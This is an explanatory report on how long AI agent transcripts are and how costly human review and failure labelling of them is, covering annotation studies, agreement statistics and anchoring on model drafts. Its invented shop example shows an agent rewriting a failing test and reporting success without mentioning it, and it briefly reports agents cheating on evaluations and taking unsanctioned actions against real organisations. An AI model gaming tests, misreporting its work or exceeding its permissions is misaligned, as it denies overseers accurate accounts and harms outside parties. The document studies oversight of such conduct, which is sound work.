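# The cost of human review of long AI agent transcripts

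## What an agent transcript contains and how long it takes to read

An AI agent is a language model that reads an instruction, then repeatedly uses software tools and receives the results until it stops. One attempt at one task is a run, and the full record of a run is its transcript (many papers say "trajectory" or "trace"). Developers use agents to fix software, answer research questions from the web and probe computer networks for weaknesses. For most of these jobs, the transcript is the best evidence of what happened between the instruction and the answer.

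A person who wants to know what an agent did can read the whole transcript, read a sample of it, or give it to another language model and read that model's account. Reading the whole transcript is the most thorough option, but it is also the first to become impractical. How soon it does depends on the transcript's length and the reader's purpose.

### The parts of a transcript

The following run is invented and far shorter than most real ones. A web shop charges £70 for a £100 basket when the customer enters two discount codes, one for 10% and one for 20%, and the owner thinks the price is too low. The transcript opens with the developer's standing rules, such as which tools the agent may use, followed by the owner's request to find and fix the bug. Six steps follow. Each step is one action by the agent and the result it received.

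1. The agent writes a line of reasoning (it should first see how the project is organised) and makes a tool call, which is a request to other software, here to list every file. The output is 300 file names.
2. It opens the file that calculates prices. The output is the file itself, 400 lines long.
3. Its reasoning notes that the code adds the two percentages and takes 30% off the full price. It edits two lines so that the second discount applies to the already reduced price, which gives £72. The output repeats the edited passage.
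4. It runs the shop's automatic tests. The output lists 212 tests that passed and one that failed, because that test expects £70.
5. Its reasoning calls the test out of date, and it changes the expected figure to £72.
6. It runs the tests again. The output lists 213 passes.

The agent then reports that it has fixed the bug and that all tests pass. The tests do pass, but whether the bug is fixed depends on what the shop meant to charge. The final report doesn't mention that the agent rewrote the one test that conflicted with its change. The line that shows this is in step 5, between two long lists of passing tests.

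Real transcripts have much the same proportions. In *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from public Python projects. The average run had 40 steps and 48,400 tokens. A token is the unit in which models read and write text, and is about three quarters of an English word. Tool outputs took up 30,400 of those tokens, the initial instructions 4,400, and the agent's own messages the remaining 13,700. Of the tokens in the agent's messages, 11,900 were commands and code in tool calls. That leaves about 1,800 tokens of plain-language commentary, which a person could read in about six minutes.

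In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found an even higher share in a preliminary test of another coding agent, where tool outputs made up around 84% of an average step. The share was similar in web research. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs in which agents searched the web for answers to hard questions. Tool outputs filled 49,100 of the average 65,100 tokens, or about 75%.

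Agents produce so much of this material because they spend much of each run looking things up. *Reference Tables*, by the software company nilenso, classifies every step in 730 coding runs from each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Reading and searching made up 47% of steps for Sonnet 4.5 and 57% for GPT-5, while code edits made up 10% and 15%, respectively.

Much of a transcript is useless to a reviewer. Xiao and colleagues manually reviewed 100 transcripts and found waste in almost all of them, including listings of cache files and code that appeared three times during one edit. In one step where the agent ran a test suite, 1,714 of 1,995 tokens were waste, mostly a list of passed tests.

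Some transcripts also leave out the agent's intermediate reasoning, which reviewers would like to have. Liang and colleagues used only open-weight models, whose developers publish the model itself, because runs of these models include that reasoning. With only tool calls and outputs, a reviewer of the invented run above would see the edited test in step 5 but no stated reason for it.

### How long transcripts are

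Liang and colleagues collected failed search runs and labelled each one by hand with a model's help. The runs averaged 73.1 messages, compared with 22.2 in Who&When, an earlier collection of failed runs that they use for comparison. Length also varied widely between models, with one model's failed runs averaging 24,000 tokens and another's 118,300. Successful runs may well differ in length.

Some transcripts are longer. When Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for inspecting AI systems, released its transcript tool Docent in 2025, it wrote that a single transcript can have "hundreds of thousands of tokens".

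The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports much larger figures. According to its *More compute, more capability* (2026), about 8% of the tasks in one cyber-security suite were solved only when agents could use 10 million tokens or more, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. The companion paper by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, defines this budget as everything the model takes in plus everything it writes. An agent normally takes in its whole transcript again at every step, so the token total is not the length of the transcript. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) also found that input of this kind accounts for most of the cost of running coding agents.

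The gap between the tokens a model processes and the tokens a reviewer has to read widens as a run goes on. If each step adds *s* tokens, the transcript holds *sn* tokens after *n* steps, but the model has processed about *s*(1 + 2 + … + *n*), or roughly *sn*²/2. The average run in Xiao and colleagues' study had 40 steps of about 1,210 tokens, which made a transcript of 48,400 tokens. The formula gives 0.97 million tokens processed, close to the 1.0 million they measured. With steps of the same size, a budget of 50 million tokens would last for about 290 steps and leave a transcript of some 350,000 tokens. These rough estimates are probably low, because AISI's agents replace older parts of the record with a summary when it grows too long, so each later step uses fewer tokens and the budget covers more steps.

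### What reading costs

The time that people need to read a set of transcripts in full is

*reading time = runs × words per run ÷ reading speed × readers per run*

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults who read English non-fiction silently averaged 238 words a minute, and most fell between 175 and 300. The table uses 240 words a minute and the usual rule of thumb of 0.75 words per token.

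| Transcript | Tokens | Hours for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| Average coding run (Xiao and colleagues) | 48,400 | 2.5 |
| Average failed search run (Liang and colleagues) | 65,100 | 3.4 |
| Average failed search run, model with the longest runs (Liang and colleagues) | 118,300 | 6.2 |
| Estimate for a 50-million-token budget | 350,000 | 18 |
| One million tokens | 1,000,000 | 52 |

A slow reader at 175 words a minute would need 4.7 hours to read the transcript of the average failed search run, and a fast reader at 300 would need 2.7. Having three people read each of 1,000 transcripts of this length, to measure whether they agree, would take about 10,000 hours, or between five and six years of full-time work for one person.

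These figures are rough and can be too high or too low. Reviewers read a list of 212 passing tests faster than a magazine article. Brysbaert reports older estimates by the reading researcher Ronald Carver of 450 words a minute for skimming and 650 for scanning a text for particular words, but finds evidence only for a difference between reading and scanning. A reviewer who read the reasoning in an average failed search run at normal speed and scanned the tool outputs at 650 words a minute would finish in about an hour and three quarters, half the time in the table. But scanning makes some errors easier to miss. Liang and colleagues report that search agents often fail by trusting an unverified source or overlooking key evidence, and a reviewer catches these errors by comparing the web page in the tool output with what the agent concluded from it.

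Code, by contrast, can take longer to review than its word count suggests. It breaks into more tokens per word than prose does, so the rule of thumb for converting tokens to words overstates the number of words, but a reviewer may have to spend several minutes on a single line, open other files, or run the program. Passing tests are not a good reason to skip this work. In nilenso's data, 592 of the 730 runs by Sonnet 4.5 reached a clean test result after the agent's last edit to the code, but the benchmark's own checks rejected the solution in 316 of those 592. (nilenso identified the clean results with automatic rules, so the counts may not be exact.) Prose reading speeds don't help estimate how long a reviewer would need to tell the rejected solutions from the accepted ones.

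### Longer tasks

Agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could two years ago. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half of the time. AISI uses a stricter threshold of 80% success for its cyber-security tasks, and estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

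That estimate assumed a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. When AISI raised the budget to 50 million, the trend for models of the past year became about 60% steeper, and the horizon of the best current models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. A time horizon therefore means little without its token budget. Human working time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, as AISI acknowledges, and METR (2026) observes that many benchmarks based on human abilities stop being useful once models get very good. This weakens the measurements most at long horizons, where reviewers would most like to have them.

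A 14-hour horizon is the time a person would take to do the task, not the time it takes to read the transcript. Agents differ a great deal in how much text they produce while working. On the same 730 coding tasks, the median run had 78 steps with Sonnet 4.5 and 53 with GPT-5. In the failed search runs that Liang and colleagues studied, one model averaged 7.4 tool calls and another 65.9.

Tasks that take humans longer still tend to take agents more tokens. AISI studied 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own, and found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose in proportion to the human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the tokens by between 1.6 and 2, with wide variation around the trend. Tokens spent grow faster than the transcript does, so reading time should still increase with task length, but more slowly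 than the task length itself.

### Why people review runs

How much of a transcript someone has to read depends on what they want from it. A developer whose agent has failed wants to find the step that was the root cause. They know the answer was wrong and can work backwards from it, but they have to read far enough back to be sure that no earlier step had already made failure inevitable.

An organisation that tests models is concerned instead with whether its results are valid. AISI points out that a bug can stop an agent from solving a task it is capable of, so the pass rate understates the model's ability. Cheating makes the pass rate overstate it. One broken tool or stolen answer is enough to invalidate a result, so a reviewer can stop after finding one but has to check the whole run to rule them out. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that manually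 reviewing every transcript for cheating would have been infeasible given the number of models and benchmarks it had evaluated.

Reading only a sample of transcripts is hardest to defend after an incident, because investigators have to establish everything the agents did and to whom. AISI had to do this in 2026 when agents in one of its cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three investigators had some 1,300 transcripts to review.

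The remaining purpose is training, in which developers use human judgements of a model's work to adjust the model. For agents, these judgements come in two forms. Whole-run feedback is one judgement on an entire run, either a score or a preference for one run over another. Step-level feedback consists of separate judgements on individual steps. For 1,000 coding runs of 40 steps, whole-run feedback requires 1,000 judgements and step-level feedback up to 40,000. Whole-run feedback also provides less information. If the owner of the invented shop marks the run as a success, that mark applies equally to the sound reading of the price file in step 2 and the rewritten test in step 5.

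## Labelling failed runs by hand, 2025 to 2026

Researchers who study why agents fail need many failed runs labelled with what went wrong. The most common label is the root-cause step, the step the annotator holds responsible for the failure. Labelling an ordinary transcript by reading it in full takes two to three hours, so a small team can label a few hundred runs this way. Several newer collections contain more than a thousand runs, and their annotators either changed how they read or started from labels drafted by a language model.

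### Three collections from 2025

Much of the later work builds on three collections from 2025. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues gathered runs in which several agents share a task and send each other messages. They sorted the failures into 14 types, such as repeating a step or stopping too early, and called the scheme MAST. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the collection has 1,642 runs from seven agent frameworks, labelled by a language model. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues reused the much smaller human-labelled part of the published data, which has 19 runs with three annotators each.

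Cemri and colleagues also compared their model's labels with those of experts. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) gives the result as 94% accuracy and a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If two annotators agree on a share *p* of cases and would agree on a share *c* by chance, then

*κ* = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Taken together, the two MAST figures imply a chance agreement of about 74%. That is plausible, because most of the 14 types are absent from any one run, and two annotators who mostly answer "absent" will often agree. The 0.77 compares a model with experts, though, so it is no guide to how far the experts agreed with one another.

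The second collection, Who&When, comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) by Zhang, Yin and colleagues. It has 184 failed runs, and human annotators labelled each with the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. A mistake is decisive if correcting that one step, with everything before it unchanged and everything after it done properly, would have turned the failure into a success. The root-cause step is the one with the earliest decisive mistake. Annotators normally judge this from the transcript alone, without rerunning the agent. Most of the runs are short, with 126 averaging about 9 steps and the other 58 about 52.

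Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) built the third collection, TRAIL, from 148 runs on general and coding tasks. They classified each error as one of reasoning, planning or execution and linked it to a span, the logging software's record of a single operation. The average run has 13.4 spans. Together the three collections contain about 350 runs with human labels, most of them much shorter than the transcripts of current agents.

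Even on runs of this size, human labels can leave out the cause of a failure. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 58 longer Who&When runs crashed after the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the agent in charge of the others. In 25 of these, the experiment's own software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the annotators blamed an agent other than the one in charge. They may well have noticed the crash and left it out because their instructions were to name an agent and a step, and a software fault is neither. But anyone who uses these labels to test an automatic fault-finder will give it credit for naming the wrong cause. Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a simple text search of all 184 transcripts.

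### How larger studies reduced the reading

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTracer*, kept human annotators but had them read failed runs backwards. The annotators, who also wrote the paper, worked on 3,326 coding runs. For each failed run, they started with the output of the failing test and looked for the step that had directly produced the error. They then traced back through the earlier decisions that had led to that step until they reached steps with no error. They labelled the earliest faulty decision in the chain as the root-cause step. One annotator handled all the runs of a given task, up to 15, and so had to learn the task and its reference solution only once. In doubtful cases, annotators could open the agent's working environment and check.

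Backward tracing reduces careful reading, but the annotator still has to look at every step, because Li and colleagues also wanted each step assigned to a phase of the work, such as installing software or editing code. The method also needs a visible failure to start from. In the invented discount-code run, the agent rewrote the only test that failed, so an annotator would have had nothing to trace back from. Tracing back from one failing test can also miss a second fault. In 26 of the 95 failed runs they analysed, Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault that had contributed to the failure.

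Two annotators separately labelled a random 15% of the runs, about 500, to measure reliability. Their kappa for the root-cause step was 0.73. Li and colleagues do not mention model-drafted labels, so this figure comes closest to measuring independent human agreement among the larger studies. Outsiders might agree less often than authors who share an understanding of what the labels mean.

When an agent's web search fails, there is no failing test from which to trace the error. Liang and colleagues judged that reading each transcript from end to end without guidance would be "prohibitively slow", so they had Claude Opus 4.6 read it first. The model received the question, the agent's wrong answer, the correct answer and the complete transcript, and proposed a few regions where the error might be, with a reason and an error type for each. Four annotators from the author team checked the proposals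 against the transcript and could move, relabel or discard them.

At an average of 3.4 hours per transcript, reading all 1,243 runs once would have taken about 4,200 hours, or about 1,050 hours per annotator. Only one person labelled each run, so there is no figure for agreement between annotators. To allow for doubt, Liang and colleagues had the annotator mark a window of messages in each run, 4.3 messages long on average, within which any choice of step counts as acceptable. The annotators also excluded 431 of the original 1,674 failed runs, for reasons that included damaged records, flawed questions and several equally serious errors in the same run, where no one step could be identified as the cause.

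Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 runs of command-line coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps in total. In each of the 1,184 failed runs, they marked three points: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. Half of the failed runs had reached the decisive error by step 7, the point after which the agent never recovered by about step 12, and the first visible sign by about step 16. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted every label and cited evidence for it. Two annotators then separately reviewed the complete transcript, checked the evidence and decided each label. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label, and they settled the remaining differences by discussion.

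Zhao and colleagues adopted this method because fully manual labelling would have cost too much, but the source of the saving is not obvious. Their average run had about 35 steps. If those steps were as long as the ones Xiao and colleagues measured, a full reading would take about 2.2 hours, and two readings of every failed run would take about 5,200 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. A draft doesn't shorten the transcript. Apart from the time spent writing out labels, it can save work only if annotators read faster or more selectively because they know what to look for. An annotator looking mainly for the evidence a draft cites is also less likely to find an error the draft missed.

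None of these teams reports how many hours its annotators spent, so the reading times here are estimates that assume they read the transcripts in full. The real totals could be half as large if people skimmed the tool outputs, and smaller still if they read only the parts a model had flagged.

Wang and colleagues went furthest by using a model as the only annotator. They wrote a protocol of about four pages with 38 fields for each run, such as where the error began, what evidence contradicted it and whether any agent noticed. Separate instances of Claude each read one whole transcript and filled in the fields. Even without human annotators, the budget covered only 96 of the 203 runs from Who&When and MAST, and one of those 96 turned out to have a correct answer.

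They had excluded seven runs longer than 200,000 characters on the grounds that no human or model reads that much in one pass. That limit is hard to defend for models. It is about 50,000 tokens, at roughly four characters per token, which is close to the length of an average coding run. The longest transcript in the collection that Liang and colleagues built with Claude's help has 476,600 tokens.

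They give no figure for agreement between people, but they compared the model's choices with the human labels in Who&When, which the model had not seen. The model chose the same step as the human label for the origin of the failure in 40 of 88 runs, and was within one step in 52. It was within one step in 66% of the short runs and 45% of the long ones. That difference is partly due to chance, since in a 9-step run a guess in the middle is within one step of a third of the possible answers.

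When the model's label differed from the human one, the model usually chose an earlier step. It did so in 37 runs, by a median of 3 steps, often because a plan already contained the false assumption that an agent later acted on. The definitions allow for this, since Wang and colleagues wanted the first step at which something went wrong and led to the failure, whereas Who&When asks for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The comparison therefore shows that the model's labels are related to the human ones, but not which are right when they differ.

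*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used more annotators and more drafts per run. It covered 400 failed runs from τ²-Bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, and 110 from SWE-Bench Pro, which tests them on long coding tasks. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each drafted a label naming the root-cause step, with access to the task specification and details of how the run had failed. Three annotators from a pool of 20 then labelled each run, using the same information and all three drafts. A label stood if at least two of the three annotators chose the same step.

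| Study | Runs | Who decided the label | Model drafts | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 3,326 | One author, with a second for 15% of runs | None described | 0.73 |
| Liang and colleagues | 1,243 | One author | One | Not measured |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 failed | Two annotators | One | 0.78 to 0.94 |
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | 400 | Majority of three annotators | Three | 0.91 |
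| Qi and colleagues, coding | 86 of 110 | Majority of three annotators | Three | 0.67 |
| Wang and colleagues | 96 | A model | Not applicable | Not measured |

The agreement figures are kappa values. Those from Li and colleagues and Qi and colleagues are for the root-cause step, while the range from Zhao and colleagues covers several labels.

### What a draft does to agreement

The highest kappas in the table come from annotators who saw a model's answer before giving their own. People who start from a suggested answer may stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Two annotators who see the same suggested answer can therefore agree because both kept it, even if they would have chosen different steps on their own.

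A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each annotator keeps the draft without real scrutiny in a share *a* of runs. In the other runs they judge for themselves, and their choice matches the draft, or the other annotator's own choice, with probability *q*. The two then agree with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*²)*q*

If *q* is 0.5, meaning that people working alone would agree half of the time, two annotators who each keep 75% of the drafts without scrutiny agree in 78% of runs. If each keeps 94%, they agree in 94%. When the choice is among dozens of steps, chance agreement is close to zero and kappa is almost the same as the raw percentage, so these two cases reproduce both ends of the range that Zhao and colleagues report. Careful annotators who ignored the draft and nearly always reached the same answer would produce the same range, so the kappas are consistent with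 both explanations. They measure how consistently two people correct the same draft, which is useful to know but is not independent agreement.

To check for anchoring, Qi and colleagues counted how often each model's proposed step matched the final label. This is close to a measure of how often the annotators overruled the draft.

| Model that wrote the draft | Customer-service runs | Coding runs |
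|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.2% | 55.8% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that no single model consistently determined the final labels. The figures support this, since the annotators rejected Gemini's proposal in more than two thirds of the coding runs and so weren't simply copying it. When three drafts disagree, a reader also has to compare them with the transcript, whereas they could accept a single draft without checking it.

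But the check doesn't rule out anchoring, because annotators could have taken most of their answers from a mix of the models' drafts. In the coding runs the three match rates add up to 136%, so the share of final labels that match at least one draft could be anywhere from just over half to 100%. Qi and colleagues don't report that share, and even a high one could just mean that the drafts were usually right.

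In their main experiment, Qi and colleagues asked the same three models to find the root-cause step again, this time without the task specification or the details of the failure, and scored the answers against the final labels. GPT-5.4 matched the label in 10.5% of coding runs, compared with 55.8% for its draft. Gemini matched it in 52.5% of customer-service runs, compared with 76.8% for its draft. Some of the gap must come from the missing information, and Qi and colleagues also shortened long transcripts in the second test. Some of it could come from annotators moving their labels towards the drafts they had seen, but there is no way to tell how much from this design.

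Anchoring would affect model rankings as well as the kappas, because researchers use these labels to rank models at finding errors. If annotators lean towards a model's drafts, that model starts with an advantage. All three models that drafted labels for Qi and colleagues also appear in their ranking. Liang and colleagues avoided this by leaving their drafting model out of the test, although they included Claude Opus 4.8, a later model from the same family. It placed the root-cause step less accurately than GPT-5.5 did under most of the methods they tried, so any family advantage was too small to put it first. *Ask Your Advisor* raises a similar concern about a model that judged runs involving another model from its own family. The researchers checked 40 runs by hand and agreed with the judge's main label in 87.5% of them.

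### Runs that drop out before anyone measures agreement

A second problem with the kappa of 0.67 for coding runs is that it leaves out the runs in which no two annotators chose the same step. Qi and colleagues labelled 110 coding runs, removed 24 for this reason, and calculated agreement on the remaining 86.

The reported figures allow an estimate of agreement across all 110 runs. In the 86 runs where at least two of the three annotators chose the same step, an average of 66.7% of annotator pairs agreed. A unanimous run contributes 100% to that average and a run where only two agreed contributes 33.3%, so about half of the 86 must have been unanimous. That gives roughly 43 runs with full agreement, 43 with a majority and 24 with no agreement. Across all 110 runs, about 52% of pairs agreed, and kappa would be close to 0.52. The annotators had received training, the details of the failing tests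 and three suggested answers.

Removing runs that annotators couldn't agree on is reasonable if the aim is a benchmark with dependable answers. But developers can't remove their own failed runs, and they would probably most want help with the ones that annotators disagree about. The same concern applies to the 431 runs that Liang and colleagues discarded, although some of those were not real failures.

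In a smaller but harder exercise by Qi and colleagues, three computer-science undergraduates marked every error in 50 failed runs, not just the decisive one, and had to cite evidence for each. The paper mentions no model drafts for this part. Agreement between the annotators, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.54. The runs averaged 7.6 errors each, counting only those that all three had marked.

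The students then classified each of the 331 errors that were not the root cause as repaired by the agent, persisting, or having no consequence. Their agreement fell to a kappa of 0.38. Qi and colleagues write that they kept only unanimous answers to this question, yet they report an outcome for all 331 errors, which is hard to reconcile with such low agreement. The drafts cannot be assumed to explain all of the difference between 0.54 and the higher kappas in the main study, because marking every error is a different task from choosing one step and the runs came from other benchmarks.

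### What a clean test would look like

To measure how drafts affect human labels, researchers would need one group of people to label runs with drafts and a different group to label the same runs without them. Anyone who did both would already know the transcripts the second time. Both groups would need the same instructions and the same information about the failure, so that the draft was the only difference.

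With two people per run in each group, comparing the labels of the two who saw no draft would measure how much people agree independently. Comparing how often each group chose the step the draft proposed would measure the draft's influence. If the group without the draft chose that step in 50% of runs and the group with it did so in 70%, the draft would have shifted the labels by 20 percentage points. Recording the hours each group spent would also show how much time a draft saves.

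Such a shift could improve the labels, since a draft may point to a line on page 90 of a transcript that a tired reader would have skipped. To find out whether it does, researchers could include some deliberately wrong drafts and count how many people keep them. They could also correct the chosen step and run the agent again from there, but they would need a comparison group, because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt anyway. When Liang and colleagues simply restarted 213 failed runs of one model, 9.4% of them succeeded.

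For the test, two people working without a draft would need about 680 hours to label 100 failed search runs of average length, compared with about 4,200 hours to read the whole collection once. A sample of that size could detect a shift of around 10 percentage points or more, which is enough to tell whether a kappa of 0.9 is mostly due to the draft.

A cheaper version would have each annotator label the run first, then see the draft and decide whether to change the label. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a similar procedure that uses failure categories instead of drafts. Three annotators described in their own words what had gone wrong in each of 200 failed runs, and only then saw the researchers' list of categories. With drafts, the number of changed labels would indicate how much the draft influenced annotators, without doubling the number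 of annotators. This number would probably underestimate the influence, since people who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

Labelling software could collect some of this evidence during ordinary work. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which a model answers the annotator's questions first and the annotator then edits its answers. The tool records whether each answer came from a person or the model, and it can compare any two sets of labels. The agreement reported so far is between two models, which matched on 91% of 22 answers across six runs (kappa 0.82). A project that used the tool with human annotators could publish how often they kept the model's answer. It could also hide the model's answers for a random tenth of its runs to measure how often annotators reach the same answer on their own.

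## LongRCA Bench: how far reviewers agree on where a run went wrong

In most of the larger labelling projects, annotators saw a model's answer before giving their own, so their agreement is weak evidence of what people would choose alone. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a model only to help annotators navigate each run. The model wrote factual summaries of the activity and was told not to judge what had caused the failure, and the annotators chose the root-cause step themselves. When two annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step 40% of the time.

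### How the annotators worked

The annotators were 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science. The runs they annotated came from five benchmarks, which test agents on repairing software, working in a terminal, planning trips, handling service requests and using websites. TravelPlanner, the trip-planning benchmark, supplied 685 of the final 1,140 runs. Each transcript contains several named roles, such as a planner, a web surfer and a checker.

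For each run, the annotator received the task, the complete transcript and the benchmark's verdict. They had to name the responsible role and the root-cause step, and write a rationale that cited evidence from the transcript. The team used a practice round on 100 runs to refine how annotators searched transcripts and recorded evidence, but did not change the definition of a root cause. The main round produced 1,343 complete labels for 1,041 runs. Of these, 747 had one label, 286 had two and 8 had three. Two experts settled the disagreements, and a final check covered every run. Of the 1,200 runs reviewed, the team dropped 60 because the cause remained ambiguous, the label was invalid or there was too little evidence.

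The runs averaged 156 steps, with a median of 145 and a range from 10 to 728. A step is one entry in the log, so an action and its result can count as two. The average transcript has about 182,000 characters, or roughly 46,000 tokens, and would take one person about 2.4 hours to read in full.

Annotators typically took 30 to 40 minutes per label. Even scanning the average transcript at 650 words a minute would take more than 50 minutes, so most annotators must have skipped much of the text. They relied mainly on the model's summaries to decide what to skip. At 35 minutes each, the labels in the main round took roughly 780 hours.

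### Two definitions of the root cause

Zhang and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest recorded step that introduces a decisive error, provided the error is relevant to the failure and nobody repairs it before the run ends. Under their rules, if one agent carries out another's faulty instruction, the root cause is the instruction, but if the agent receiving the instruction departs from a sound one, the root cause is that agent's own step. If a checker overlooks an existing error, the root cause is still the step that introduced it.

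*Who&When* uses the other common definition, a counterfactual one that selects the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The two definitions often select the same step, but reviewers apply them differently. With the *LongRCA Bench* definition, they trace an error back to where it entered the record, whereas the counterfactual definition requires them to imagine how the run would have gone if a step had been corrected.

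One of the trip-planning runs shows how careful reviewers can reach different answers. A traveller wants a three-day trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale for at most $1,200. At step 72, an accommodation search returns a list of prices that are not labelled as per night or per stay. The lodging agent then makes notes on five properties. It records one at $483 for two nights at step 73 and another, called Lefferts, at $317 for two nights at step 74, but TravelPlanner's prices are per night. The agents choose Lefferts and a checker approves the budget. Later, a manager corrects an arithmetic error in the food and activities allowance but doesn't correct the $317. Flights cost $596 and two nights at Lefferts cost $634, so the trip comes to $1,230 before any food.

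A reviewer who follows the definition in *LongRCA Bench* would choose step 73, the published label, because the misreading first appears there and nobody repairs it. A reviewer who applies the counterfactual definition could object that the agents did not choose the property in step 73, so correcting that note alone would have changed nothing. This reviewer would choose step 74, the earliest step where a correction could have helped.

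Even step 74 may not be the root cause. After the flights, the traveller had $604 left for two nights, food and local transport. If the search found nothing cheap enough, the run could have succeeded only with different flights, and the root cause would be the step where the agents chose the original ones. To settle this, the reviewer would have to check the search results for affordable options the agents didn't take.

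Who&When also assumes that everything after the correction goes right. Correcting step 73 is then enough, because the agent would also get step 74 right. Taken literally, though, the assumption makes almost any early slip decisive, even a harmless one, because correcting it would prevent every later mistake.

These reviewers have all read and understood the same lines. Someone who didn't know that TravelPlanner prices are nightly would see nothing wrong at step 73 or 74, and might blame the arithmetic slip instead. That would be a case of missed evidence, because the slip was repaired and anyone can look up the rule on prices. The benchmark's automatic check also recorded this run as failing on common-sense requirements and never ran its budget test, so a reviewer who started from the recorded failure could reasonably look for a different error.

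### How often two annotators agreed

The 294 runs with more than one label give 310 pairs of labels. The annotators named the same role in 66.1% of pairs and the same step in 40.3%. Counting steps up to five apart as a match raises step agreement only to 50.3%.

| Distance between the two chosen steps | All 310 pairs | 205 pairs that named the same role | 105 pairs that named different roles | Practice round, 296 pairs |
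|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% | 59.0% | 3.8% | 24.7% |
| 1 to 5 steps | 10.0% | 8.3% | 13.3% | 13.2% |
| 6 to 20 steps | 11.6% | 8.3% | 18.1% | 15.5% |
| More than 20 steps | 38.1% | 24.4% | 64.8% | 46.6% |

Chance agreement on the exact step is close to zero, so kappa is also about 0.40. Chance accounts for more of the agreement on the role, because most runs have only two to seven roles and reviewers blame some far more often than others. If the runs with several labels resemble the whole collection, chance would produce agreement in about 30% of pairs, and kappa for the role would be about 0.5.

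The low figures also limit how accurate any one annotator can have been. Suppose each run has one right answer and an annotator finds it with probability *p*. Two independent annotators then agree with probability at least *p*², because they can also agree on a wrong answer. If *p*² is at most 0.403, *p* is at most about 0.63. This limit also holds for the average annotator when some runs are harder than others. So more than a third of the individual labels would have been wrong before the final check. Most runs had only one label, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many labels the check changed.

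Other teams have reported higher agreement without model drafts. Li and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.73 for the root-cause step in coding runs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators who knew agent systems well labelled failed multi-agent runs. Their first-round agreement was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can give partial credit for near misses. They then discussed the uncertain runs until everyone agreed.

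Longer runs may explain the lower figure in *LongRCA Bench*, but the evidence is thin. The studies also differ in their annotators, tasks and definitions, and Zhang and colleagues break down results by run length only for automatic methods, not for human agreement. The best automatic method found the labelled step in 34.8% of runs with up to 63 steps, and in 18.5% to 23.6% of runs in each of four longer groups. Accuracy didn't fall steadily with length, as the 23.6% was for the longest group. The mix of benchmarks also changes from group to group, so the lower accuracy on longer runs may not be due to length.

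### Unclear questions and missed evidence

Few of the disagreements were between neighbouring steps, such as 73 and 74 in the trip-planning run. The annotators chose different steps in 185 pairs, and their choices were within five steps of each other in only 31 of these and more than 20 apart in 118. In 101 of the 185 pairs, they also blamed different roles. Annotators who disagreed were mostly giving different explanations of the failure, which can happen because a reviewer understood the question differently or missed something.

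*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that the question is unclear because many failures have several valid root causes, depending on what the reviewer thinks the agents should have done. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, and so counts the step where they start writing code as an error. Another analyst considers that step acceptable. Rereading the transcript won't resolve this disagreement, because the analysts differ on what the agents should have done.

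To measure this, they hired three experts with 5 to more than 10 years of experience in AI and had each annotate 289 runs. The experts marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, explained why, and said what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. The longer runs averaged 33 steps and took each expert about 31 minutes, or nearly a minute per step. The annotators for *LongRCA Bench* spent about 13 seconds per log entry. Lack of time is therefore a less likely explanation for the disagreements among these three experts, although steps aren't the same size in the two collections.

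The percentages can't show that the experts held different views. An expert who overlooked an error and one who judged it acceptable would both leave the step unmarked. The two cases can't be told apart from the written reasons, because the experts gave reasons only for the steps they marked.

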